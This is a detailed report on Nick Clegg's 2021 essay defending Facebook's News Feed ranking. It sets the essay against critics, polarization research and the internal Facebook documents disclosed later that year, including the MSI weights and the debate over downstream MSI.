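# Nick Clegg's 2021 essay "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango"

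## Facebook's ranking and its critics before March 2021

*You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango* is an essay of about 5,000 words that Nick Clegg published on the blogging site Medium on 31 March 2021. Clegg, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats and deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, was then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs and communication. The essay is about the software that selects and orders the posts each Facebook user sees, and it argues that users share responsibility for the outcome. This report's account of the essay is based on an extract that Facebook's newsroom published and on coverage that quotes the full text.

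### How the News Feed ranked posts

The News Feed, renamed Feed in 2022, is Facebook's main scrolling list of posts. The standard version used engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise act on them. Users could instead choose Most Recent, a chronological feed that showed the newest posts first. Facebook (2021) explained the ranking process in an engineering post of 26 January, using an imaginary user named Juan as an example.

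When Juan opens the app, the system gathers every post that his friends, groups and pages have shared with him since his last login. It also adds some older posts that he never reached last time or that his friends have since discussed in the comments. The average user has more than 1,000 such posts a day. A lightweight model cuts the list to about 500, and larger neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each one, based on features such as the post's type, its age and how often he interacts with its author.

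The system then adds the predictions into a single score:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is that action's weight. The system sorts the posts by V, then makes a final pass to break up runs of similar items, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5. A photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.25. A political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.35, so it ranks higher, even though Juan is more likely to like or comment on the photo. If a comment counted only 2, the photo would rank higher, with a score of 0.22 against 0.17.

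Facebook chooses how to weight the predictions, which are shaped by Juan's past behavior. The company says it bases the weights on surveys asking people which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and that the weights can differ from person to person. Tech Policy Press' *It's not you, Juan, it's us* found this hard to reconcile with what happened next. The engineering post presented users as deciding what is meaningful, but a day later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told investors that people did not want “politics and fighting to take over their experience” and that the News Feed would change accordingly.

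### The change of January 2018

Fortune (2018) reported that on 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have “more meaningful social interactions”. Facebook named a measure, MSI, after the phrase. It scores likes, reactions, comments and reshares by weight. The public learned the weights only in 2021, from documents that the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed.

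The same day, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how the ranking would change. The system already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher. The change would favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses, and pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most. Mosseri expected posts such as a friend's request for advice or a news article “prompting lots of discussion” to do well.

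The one exception Mosseri made was that Facebook would continue to demote “engagement-bait”, meaning posts that goad people into commenting. Demoting a post lowers its ranking score so that fewer people see it, but does not remove it. Otherwise, the announcement gave no way to distinguish a good discussion from a long quarrel in the comments, which is also a back-and-forth discussion.

### The critics Clegg named

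Clegg begins with four critics. The harshest, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic, argued in *Facebook is a Doomsday Machine* (2020) that negligence was only part of the problem and that nobody, including Zuckerberg, could control the product. In a passage that Gruber (2020) reproduced, she argued that moderation, some regulation or an antitrust suit could not have kept the social web healthy, because the harm is in its “very architecture”. ArtsJournal's *Facebook’s Doom Machine* (2020) quotes her explanation that Facebook builds features such as reaction buttons to make responding easy, because advertisers value scale and engagement. These features encourage people to share whatever will provoke a strong response.

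Clegg quotes LaFrance's definition of a Doomsday Machine as a device whose “sole purpose” is “destroying all human life”. In the opening of her article, carried by RealClearPolicy's *Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine* (2020), these words describe a thought experiment about buried nuclear warheads, though a reader who has only Clegg's essay might think they describe Facebook. LaFrance also grants that Facebook cannot reduce a city to ruins in an instant, in a passage reposted on the blog *Negation Aspiration vol. 253* (2020). Clegg sets out to rebut her claim, excerpted in Hot Air's *Facebook is a doomsday machine* (2020), that people are “powerless to resist forces of manipulation and exploitation”.

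*The Social Dilemma*, a film by Jeff Orlowski that Netflix released in September 2020, combines interviews with former technology workers and a scripted story about a family. Clegg picks out the scenes in which engineers in a control room manipulate a teenage boy through his phone. The Quint's *Here’s What Facebook Said About Netflix Docu ‘The Social Dilemma’* describes the film's algorithm as a three-person avatar that watches the user and feeds him material to keep him hooked for hours. Orlowski made the same allegation in an interview in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*, saying that companies had worked out what people are most vulnerable to and designed their apps to bring them back.

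In *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), Facebook defended itself by saying that its News Feed teams had no incentive to increase time spent and that the 2018 ranking change had cut use by 50 million hours a day. On 31 January 2018, less than three weeks after Mosseri had promised updates “over the next few months”, executives were already discussing a fall of roughly 5% in time spent, Fortune (2018) reported. If those are the same hours, most of them had gone before the new ranking was fully in place, which weakens Facebook's defense. A fall in total hours is also weak evidence of which posts rise to the top in the hours that remain.

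The third critic is the Harvard social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, who also appears in Orlowski's film. According to Clegg, she describes a world in which technology companies have built a massive surveillance system that lets them manipulate people's “attitudes, opinions and desires”. Clegg is an opponent summarizing a long book in one sentence, but his summary shows which part of the book he thought needed an answer.

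Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, made a more practical complaint. In a January 2021 column quoted in Pixel Envy's *The World Through Social Media Algorithms*, she wrote that people had “lost control of what we see, read — and even think” to the largest social media companies. She dated this to around 2016, when Twitter and Instagram joined Facebook and YouTube in ranking by algorithm. In a part excerpted by Hot Air's *Social-media algorithms rule how we see the world* (2021), she wrote that such feeds also gave the widest reach to attacks, misinformation and conspiracy theories, and that Facebook had hidden the setting that switched the feed back to Most Recent. Stern wanted the companies to fix these problems, and hers is the only one of the four complaints that a company could partly address by adding a button.

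### What had leaked from inside Facebook

Facebook's own staff had voiced similar worries, some of which had been public for ten months when Clegg's essay appeared. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) used internal documents and interviews for *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 26 May 2020. They quoted a slide from a 2018 presentation to executives: “Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness.” According to the slide, Facebook would, if left unchecked, feed users more and more divisive content to win their attention and keep them on the platform.

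The report's best-known number comes from a 2016 presentation credited to Monica Lee, a sociologist and Facebook researcher. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. According to the presentation, “64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools”, mainly “Groups You Should Join” and “Discover”.

The research that Horwitz and Seetharaman describe concerned German groups, but the finding's wording is easy to misread, and people have often repeated the figure as if it covered all of Facebook. Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*, for instance, gives it without mentioning Germany. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen also recalled a figure of about 65% for people joining neo-Nazi groups in Germany. Other employees told the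 Journal that the problem was not unique to Germany. The figure concerns suggestions of groups to join, which are a different product from the ranking of posts in the News Feed. It also lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If recommendations accounted for a similar share of joins to gardening groups, the tools did not particularly favour extremism, though they would still have led to most of the joins to extremist groups.

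In 2017 and 2018, Facebook had a task force called Common Ground and several new “Integrity Teams” looking for ways to make the site less hostile. They decided to target the vilification of opponents rather than police opinions. One idea was to let the moderators of a parenting group move a fight about vaccines into a temporary subgroup. Another was to recommend a wider range of groups than users would ordinarily come across. Common Ground warned that its work might lower engagement, and described some of its proposals as “antigrowth”.

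“Sparing Sharing” was the proposal that bore most directly on ranking. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, wanted to reduce the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Under Facebook's measures, someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items influenced the algorithms far more than someone who did so with 15, and these hyperactive users were much more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, and other executives objected. Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared enthusiastically to sell cookies, according to people who heard him. He told the Journal that he did not remember the example and that his worry was publishers with keen followers. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but said to cut the weighting by 80%, according to people briefed on the meeting. Uribe left within the year.

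Sparing Sharing survived in weakened form, but objections from the policy team ended a plan to classify hyperpolarized content, and the internal review process stopped an attempt to treat political clickbait more strictly than other clickbait. Part of the resistance was political, since several of the measures would have disproportionately affected conservative users and publishers in the United States. Kaplan said he had approved some changes and had tried to bring “discipline, rigor and responsibility” to the rest. Common Ground later disbanded.

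Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity, replied for the company the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He accused the Journal of building its story on a couple of isolated initiatives and ignoring dozens of changes that the research had informed. His list of measures against polarization began with the 2018 News Feed change and also included fact-checking, the removal of hate speech, and tighter limits on recommending pages and groups. The list fairly answers the charge that Facebook did nothing, but Rosen did not dispute the slide or the 64% figure, or discuss what had become of Sparing Sharing.

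### The staff paper and the hearing of March 2021

In March 2021, Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, and Pratiti Raychoudhury, its vice-president of research, posted a fuller defense of the company for employees on an internal forum. BuzzFeed News obtained the paper, called “What We Know About Polarization”. Cox told staff that it would help them explain to friends and family over dinner why public perceptions of Facebook were wrong.

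The paper distinguishes issue polarization, which is divergence of opinion on a topic such as taxes, from affective polarization, which is dislike of the people on the other side. Issue polarization can be healthy. Pablo Barberá, a research scientist at the company, told employees that the extension of civil rights had come out of increasing polarization. Raychoudhury said affective polarization ran counter to Facebook's mission. According to the paper, research could not clearly identify social media as “a root cause” of either kind. Barberá blamed inequality, racial divisions, politicians and partisan news, and noted that some other countries with Facebook had polarized less.

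These are reasonable points against the idea that Facebook started the trend, but Facebook could still have made it worse, as the 2018 slide had suggested. The paper included no recent data from the company's own research teams. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook called it “corporate gaslighting disguised as a research brief”. Daniel Kreiss, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, judged it “generally in line with the state of the research literature”, but added that Facebook always conducts research alongside the interests of a very large business, and that the studies cited did not get the company “entirely off the hook”. Facebook's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, answered that much of the peer-reviewed work contradicted the company's critics and that several teams were working to understand and combat polarization. John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, told the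 same staff meeting that Facebook would start to demote posts likely to draw unconstructive angry reactions.

Zuckerberg made two of the paper's arguments to Congress on 25 March. He told members that polarization was rising in America long before social networks existed, and that it was stable or falling in many countries where they are popular (transcript in House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Disinformation Nation*, 2023). He also denied that algorithms feed people content that makes them angry because it is good for business, and said he did not give the News Feed team a goal of increasing time spent.

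Members of both parties were critical at the hearing, which took place eleven weeks after the attack on the Capitol. Mike Doyle, who chaired the session, asked for a yes or no on whether Facebook bore any responsibility for the misinformation behind the "Stop the Steal" movement. Fortune (2021) reported that Zuckerberg would not give either answer. Republicans complained mostly of censorship and harm to children. Frank Pallone, the chairman of the full committee, returned to the Journal's report and cited the 64% figure, correctly tying it to Germany. Zuckerberg said that he had seen the study. When Pallone asked about the 80% cut, Zuckerberg said that he had reviewed the proposal among many others but did not remember that detail.

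Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, told Zuckerberg that she and Jan Schakowsky were preparing a bill to ban "surveillance advertising", meaning advertisements targeted using personal data. Carmi (2021), in *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, observed that this would have threatened the core of Facebook's business. Clegg published his essay six days after the hearing.

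## What the essay argued and the controls announced with it

### Users as partners

Clegg's main objection is that these critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". In his view, users and software produce the feed together. Marichal (2021), in *Facebook claims to give us what we find "meaningful"*, quotes a passage in which Clegg compares the ranking to a spam filter, saying it screens out what a user would not find meaningful and puts first what they would. Clegg concludes that ranking is "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms", a line Mills quotes in a skeptical trade-press column, *Clegg to world…it's all your fault; Lucky dip Vodafone*.

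Clegg denied that he was blaming users. He told the American broadcaster NPR that it would be foolish to say it was all their fault and equally foolish to blame "a faceless machine", according to WITF's *Facebook disputes claims it fuels political polarization and extremism* (2021).

The partnership is real but limited. By behaving differently, Juan can change the predictions in Facebook's scoring formula, but not the weights.

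Carmi, a media researcher, replied a week after the essay appeared. She took up the metaphor in its title, pointing out that most styles of tango have a leader and a follower. She listed ten things users would have to follow to be properly informed, including changing terms of service, tracking outside Facebook and the trade in their data. She also drew on a national survey and dozens of focus groups with British adults. Most participants did not know what data are. They lacked the confidence to change their privacy settings and saw little point in doing so, because they expected the companies to change them anyway. About half liked personalized services, but more than 90% did not want companies to track their behavior over time, which is how personalization works. People with less education or lower socioeconomic status understood the system least.

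Clegg's argument depends on most users finding and trusting feed controls. This research makes that doubtful, though it concerns data and privacy settings and does not show how people use feed controls.

Marichal, a political scientist, has a different worry, which would remain even if every user were well informed. He hypothesizes that a feed that gives people what they already find meaningful will affirm their views, when they also need those views challenged. He suggests that Facebook could add a "challenge my view" feature, but he doubts this remedy because people might not use it.

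### The controls of 31 March 2021

Mills could not work out what a user who disliked the results was supposed to do. Sethuraman's *More Control and Context in News Feed*, published the same day as the essay, announced several Facebook tools for such users. Clegg told NPR that the tools would let people "in effect, override the algorithm".

Favorites let users pick up to 30 friends and pages whose posts would appear higher in the ranked News Feed. Users could also view those posts as a separate list. Facebook had already released the tool to some users the previous October, and Social Media Today considered it much the same as See First, a setting Facebook introduced in 2015 to prioritize chosen friends and pages (Fortune, 2015).

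The Feed Filter Bar was a new menu at the top of the News Feed, with tabs for the ranked feed, Favorites and Most Recent. It came to Android phones first, with iPhones to follow within weeks. The bar addressed Joanna Stern's complaint that Facebook had hidden Most Recent, which already existed. However, if a user went seven days without opening Favorites or Most Recent, the bar could disappear until they swiped to bring it back (Pocket-lint, 2021).

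Accounts differ on how much Most Recent changed. Sethuraman describes it as a plain chronological feed. According to Social Media Today, the user changed only the order of posts, and the algorithm still chose which ones to include, so some could still be left out. The site gives no evidence for this.

A new control let users choose who could comment on each of their public posts. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook updates news feed to provide more control and context to users* (2021) lists the options as "Public", "Friends" and "Profiles and Pages you mention". The control could spare people abuse, but it affected only replies to their own posts, not what they saw in their feeds. It also suited publishers, and Social Media Today, citing the Guardian, linked it to a 2019 Australian ruling that made media companies liable for defamatory comments on their Facebook pages.

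"Why am I seeing this?" gave explanations without changing the ranking. Facebook had introduced it in *More Clarity, More Control* for posts from friends, pages and groups that a user followed, and in March 2021 extended it to some suggested posts from elsewhere. A user might learn that a post about basketball appeared because they had recently liked another one, because people with similar activity had interacted with it, or because it was popular nearby. Carmi called the feature useless because it did not disclose all the profile segments that had led a company to target someone, but her objection applies to the version for advertisements. For suggested posts, the more obvious gap is that the explanation does not show how much each factor counted.

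The ranked feed remained the default, even after Facebook added another chronological option in July 2022 (Associated Press, *Facebook gives users new way to see all their friends' posts*, 2022). None of the tools that Sethuraman describes let users change the ranking weights, or keep the ranked feed but stop it from favoring posts that draw comments. Users could leave the algorithm's ordering by switching to Most Recent, or move 30 accounts up within it. "Override" fairly describes switching to Most Recent, provided the user knew about the tab and kept choosing it.

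### Provocative content and advertisers

Clegg responds to the charge that Facebook promotes outrage by saying that its systems "are not designed to reward provocative content". He accepts that people will always share things that provoke strong emotions, but attributes this to human nature. In a passage quoted in The Independent's *Nick Clegg wrote 5000 words about your Facebook news feed*, he writes that Facebook counters this tendency by demoting posts that are sensational or misleading, that beg for engagement, or that fact-checkers have found false.

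Clegg's appeal to human nature also helps his critics. If people react more to provocative posts, a system that ranks by predicted reactions will rank those posts higher unless something else counteracts it, even if nobody at Facebook intends this. The Independent notes that Zuckerberg himself had said sensational content spreads more no matter where the company draws the line on what it allows, and that Facebook began demoting posts close to the line only in 2018. Clegg's defense therefore depends on how well the demotions worked, a question that internal documents reopened later in 2021.

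Clegg also argues that Facebook has no financial reason to favor such material. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, and advertisers do not want their brands next to hateful or extreme posts. In the summer of 2020, some large companies stopped advertising on Facebook over its handling of hate speech. Clegg cites the boycott as evidence that reducing such content is in the company's "financial self-interest".

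Zuckerberg had played down that pressure at the time. In a leaked transcript quoted by The Independent, he said "We're not gonna change our policies" over a threat to a small percentage of revenue, or to any percentage, and that the advertisers would probably be back soon enough. Facebook confirmed the transcript and said that it based policy on principles, not revenue. The New York Review of Books' *Flacking for Facebook* explains why he could be so unworried: most of the advertising money came from small businesses that could not afford traditional media and had few alternatives. Advertisers may well dislike hateful content, but Zuckerberg expected to wait out the boycott, so it is poor evidence that their dislike governed the ranking.

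The technology newsletter Platformer published an interview with Clegg, *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, when the essay came out. Its writer, Casey Newton, asked how Clegg could reconcile his claim with lists of the pages that drew the most engagement, which tended to be polarizing. Clegg replied that most of what people see is about pets, babies and vacations, and recommended a popular video of a mother bear crossing a road with her cubs. Both descriptions could be right, because political pages could top a list of engagement while making up a small share of what people saw. Clegg agreed that Facebook needed to publish more data to settle the matter.

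The one figure he offered was that hate speech had fallen to about 0.07% or 0.08% of content, or seven or eight of every 10,000 items a person sees. Unlike hate speech, most provocative posts do not break Facebook's rules. A bitter but permitted argument about immigration, for example, would not count toward the figure. Clegg also argued that polarizing content might give people a "sugar rush" that kept them on the site for another 10 or 20 minutes, but that Facebook wanted them to stay for 10 or 20 years. A company could plausibly want that, but it does not establish that the teams adjusting the feed from month to month were measuring effects that far ahead.

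The Independent's most telling example comes from the weeks after the November 2020 election, when Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to favor authoritative news sources. Traffic rose for CNN, NPR and the New York Times and fell for the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing Occupy Democrats, according to the New York Times report that The Independent cites. Some employees reportedly asked to keep the change, but Facebook reversed it. Human nature presumably did not change in those weeks, so the ranking must have had a large effect on how many people the partisan publishers reached. The episode shows that Facebook had another way to rank news and chose not to keep it, but it reveals little about the company's intent, and partisan content is not necessarily provocative.

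### What the polarization studies measured

Clegg writes that the evidence does not support the idea that social media is "the unambiguous driver of polarization that many assert" (quoted in *Fueling the Fire*, Barrett, Hendrix and Sims, 2021). He told Newton that he had deliberately cited only outside research and that its results were "mixed". The interview mentions two of the studies he relied on, and The Independent discusses a third that he cites in the essay.

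The most substantial work Clegg cited is *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020), which he called "Stanford research". They combined surveys from nine wealthy democracies between 1975 and 2017 in which people rated political parties, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Each person's score is the rating they gave their own party minus the average rating they gave the others, weighted by party size. A country's affective polarization is the average of these scores. In the United States, it rose from 27.0 points in 1978 to 45.9 in 2016, the steepest long-term rise of the nine. It rose less in Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, and fell in Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

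To test possible causes, Boxell and colleagues used a simple model:

E(Π) = α + βx

Π is a country's polarization in a given year, α is a fixed level for that country, x is the suspected cause, and β is the strength of its effect, which is the same for every country in the model. If the internet were the cause, polarization should have risen wherever internet use did, and fastest where use grew fastest. Internet use grew in all nine countries, and apparently faster in those where polarization fell. The rise in American polarization fits better with factors more particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news, growing racial divisions and the sorting of voters into parties by ideology and identity.

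This is good evidence against the internet as a general explanation, and Clegg could fairly cite it. But he also told Newton that polarization was flat or falling in many of the countries as social media use increased. The four-decade trends are a poor test of that claim because they begin long before Facebook existed. After 2000, polarization was rising in six of the nine countries, including Australia, Britain and Sweden, where the long-term trend was down. Boxell and colleagues called the faster rise in many countries after 2000 "consistent with a role for digital media", though digital media could not explain the growth in the United States and Canada during the 1990s. They measured internet and broadband access, not Facebook use. They also acknowledged that a cause could fail their test and still matter in America if its effect differed between countries. For example, social media might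 do more damage where the parties were already far apart.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro published a revised version of the study in 2024, extending it to twelve countries. Polarization was rising after 2000 in all of them except Britain and Germany. But growth in the share of people getting news online still had a weak or negative association with growth in polarization. The update weakens Clegg's description of the trends more than it weakens his doubts about the cause.

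Clegg also told Newton that a 2019 Pew study had found "overwhelming evidence" of people using social media to encounter other communities, religions and viewpoints. He didn't name the study, but his description fits *In Emerging Economies, Smartphone and Social Media Users Have Broader Social Networks* (Silver, Huang and Taylor, 2019), which is based on a survey of 28,122 adults in 11 countries. In Mexico, for example, 52% of social media users regularly interacted with people of a different income level, compared with 28% of non-users. The association held after the researchers accounted for age, education and sex, but they cautioned that it did not prove that the technology was the cause.

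The survey is also hard to use in defense of the News Feed because its definition of social media included WhatsApp, which does not rank posts. People can also meet others who are different from them without thinking well of them. In most of the countries, more people said that technology was making others more divided than said it was making them more open to different groups. According to IT-Online, an earlier Pew report on the same 11 countries found that in nine of them, half or more thought digital technology had made people more politically divided. These are opinions, not measurements of polarization, but so much of the survey relies on what people say about their own lives that it is hard to justify accepting only the encouraging answers.

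The third study, *Mail-In Voter Fraud* (2020), came from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Researchers there analyzed more than 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 posts on public Facebook pages to trace the false belief that postal voting would lead to widespread fraud. They concluded that Donald Trump, the Republican Party and the mass media had driven the campaign to spread it, and that social media had played a "secondary and supportive role". The study covers one falsehood over six months and does not measure polarization. The Independent adds that mass media and social media are not so easily separated, because Fox News, which had promoted the story, also had the highest interaction rate on Facebook.

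Together, the three studies give good reason to doubt that social media was the main cause of polarization, at least in the United States, but they do not rule out that it made matters worse. In September 2021, after reviewing more than 50 studies and interviewing more than 40 people, Barrett and colleagues concluded that the platforms were not "the original or main cause" of American polarization but that their use intensified it. Their report was advocacy as well as a review, and Hendrix, a co-author, edits Tech Policy Press, which had published the replies by Carmi and Marichal. Clegg hardly disagreed with the central point, though. He told Newton that he did not want to pretend social media played no part, saying "Of course it does". The remaining dispute was over how large a part it played and whether Facebook's ranking made it larger.

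The media scholars Shannon McGregor and Daniel Kreiss thought this was the wrong dispute. In Marichal's summary, they argued that racial inequality and the spread of undemocratic norms are bigger problems in American politics than polarization. A party that rejects election results does harm regardless of how the two sides feel about each other. Marichal agreed, but asked why people were becoming less democratic, and his answer pointed to Facebook.

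### Messaging apps

Clegg's last argument for looking beyond the algorithm is that bad and polarizing content also circulates on iMessage, Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, which do not rank what people send. He writes of these apps, "It's just humans talking to humans without any machine getting in the way."

The comparison shows that people can spread such content without ranking, which few of his critics would deny, but it cannot show how much ranking adds. The Independent replied that messaging apps could not broadcast a falsehood as quickly or as widely as the News Feed, and that they became most dangerous when they worked more like social networks. WhatsApp had limited how many times people could forward a message, so an app can affect how far something spreads without ranking it. Social Media Today pointed out that people may also find a post in their News Feed and then pass it on privately,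 in which case ranking has contributed to what appears on the messaging app. A better comparison would give similar people the same service with and without ranking. Facebook had run a test of that kind in 2018, but Clegg's readers did not yet know about it.

### Openness and new rules

Clegg conceded more about secrecy than about harm. He wrote that defenders of social media had often ignored or belittled its critics, and that this was a mistake. He found it unsurprising that people faced with "opaque systems operated by wealthy global companies" suspected the secrecy served the companies. He called for Facebook to be frank about how its ranking works, and for new internet rules "designed and agreed by democratically elected institutions".

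Facebook was already running a large advertising campaign in favor of regulation, and Clegg did not say in the extract what the rules should require. He defended personalized advertising, which Anna Eshoo wanted to ban, arguing that it pays for the service and is more useful to people than untargeted ads. The New York Review of Books doubted that Clegg was sincere about openness, recalling that Zuckerberg had refused for months to answer questions from the British Parliament. It also objected to his remark that "political and cultural elites" were anxious about an online conversation they could not control, because it thought the remark cast elected politicians who wanted regulation as enemies of free speech.

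Newton pointed out that Facebook owned much of the best data on polarization and might not want to look too closely. Clegg agreed that the company owed researchers more. He said it had funded work at over 40 academic institutions and was giving outside scholars "unprecedented amounts of data" for a study of the 2020 election, with results expected that summer. He hoped that in a year or so he and Newton could discuss Facebook data that academics had analyzed freely and independently. Because Clegg had decided to cite only outside research, the essay left out the company's own findings on polarization.

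## What the internal research disclosed in 2021 showed

Six months after Clegg's essay appeared, outsiders could begin to check it against the company research he had left out. Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, had copied internal documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the number at more than 1,300 in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on the documents in September 2021, and a consortium of news organizations followed in October.

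Most of the documents are posts and comment threads from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee said that anyone there could post about anything, often without much context, and that much of the "internal debate" came from people who had no part in the decisions. The released copies hide names and job titles, so readers often can't tell whose opinions had influence. Records of experiments and ranking changes are more reliable evidence than staff comments.

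### Points for comments

Clegg had written that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content". The formula for MSI, which a team settled in December 2017, had no term for provocation. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, in the Wall Street Journal, and Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, on CNN, both give these values, though they disagree about replies to event invitations. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.5 if they only shared a group or 0.3 if they were strangers.

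A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so a dismissive comment like "You have no idea what you're saying" qualified, while "Congratulations to you both" was one word too short.

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her new baby and her brother posts an attack on immigration policy. Only their friends respond, and every response counts in full. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the photo gets 200 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments. Her brother's post gets 20 likes, 30 "angry" reactions, 5 plain reshares and 20 significant comments, most of them from people arguing with each other.

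Photo: (200 × 1) + (20 × 5) + (5 × 30) = 450

Attack: (20 × 1) + (30 × 5) + (5 × 5) + (20 × 30) = 795

The photo ranked lower despite drawing three times as many responses. Comments account for 600 of the 795 points earned by the brother's post, so it would rank first even if the angry reactions earned no points. If strangers had written all 20 comments, they would have earned 180 points instead of 600, reducing the post's total to 375 and putting the photo first. The multipliers therefore gave some protection against quarrels between strangers, but not against quarrels within a family.

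These totals show what Facebook wanted the ranking to produce more of. They do not give the posts' actual places in anyone's feed, because MSI was a measure of success and the ranking used predictions of how people would respond.

Facebook's claim that it based the weights on surveys has some support. According to Metz, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. But the team had little more than a month, and Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the survey apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments. The team also used experiments that estimated how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and Facebook wanted to reverse the decline. Nothing in the reported design suggests that anyone wanted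 more anger, but the formula did not distinguish kind comments from cruel ones.

### How publishers and parties responded

Within months of the ranking change, many users told Facebook in surveys during the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or other commenters. Peretti also had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

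According to Metz, a Facebook researcher found in a November 2018 memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern extended to 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and the stories that start fights may also be the ones people most want to read. The researcher nonetheless concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission", and compared the content to fast food, whose short-term value was not worth the long-term harm. The researcher was complaining that Facebook promoted such posts, whereas Clegg later used much the same reasoning, with his phrase "sugar rush", to argue that Facebook had no interest in promoting them.

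The best-known evidence about politics comes from a note dated 1 April 2019 about a research trip to Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the ranking change. Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

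Politicians who run negative campaigns have a motive for blaming Facebook, and outside data only partly support their account. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the public posts of Poland's main parties. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts did well, but afterward negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. However, the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. His data are better evidence of a change in what got shared than of parties changing their posts in response.

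Later studies are similarly mixed. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) coded 8,153 posts by parties in twelve countries during the 2019 European Parliament campaign. Negative posts were less common than positive and neutral ones but were shared more. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analyzed about six million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries, including Poland, and found that negative posts got less engagement. Their data can't show what happened in 2018, because they begin in January 2020, when Facebook was about to revise the weights, and cover news organizations instead of parties. The results are still evidence against the claim that negative posts always get more engagement on Facebook.

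### The boost for reshares

Facebook's data scientists had stronger evidence about reshares. In internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz quote, they wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." In April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which are posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

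The team later concentrated on downstream MSI, a boost for posts likely to draw comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. If Ana posted a rumor, an ordinary prediction would cover only what Ben would do when he saw it. Downstream MSI also covered what Ben's friends might do if he shared it, and their friends after them, so the rumor could rise in Ben's feed because it was likely to draw comments and shares further along the chain.

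In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other categories. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She said he was open to testing, but Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

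Haugen described this to the Senate in October 2021 as a choice "to not remove downstream MSI", according to Good Morning America. Her description is accurate but omits the partial removal and the openness to tests. An undated Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes one such test, a month-long trial on 4% of users in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence. The trial was to compare three ways of slowing viral posts, one of which was to remove downstream MSI for all content. According to the plan, the software for recognizing civic posts missed many of them in those countries, so a rule that applied only to recognized civic posts would miss them too.

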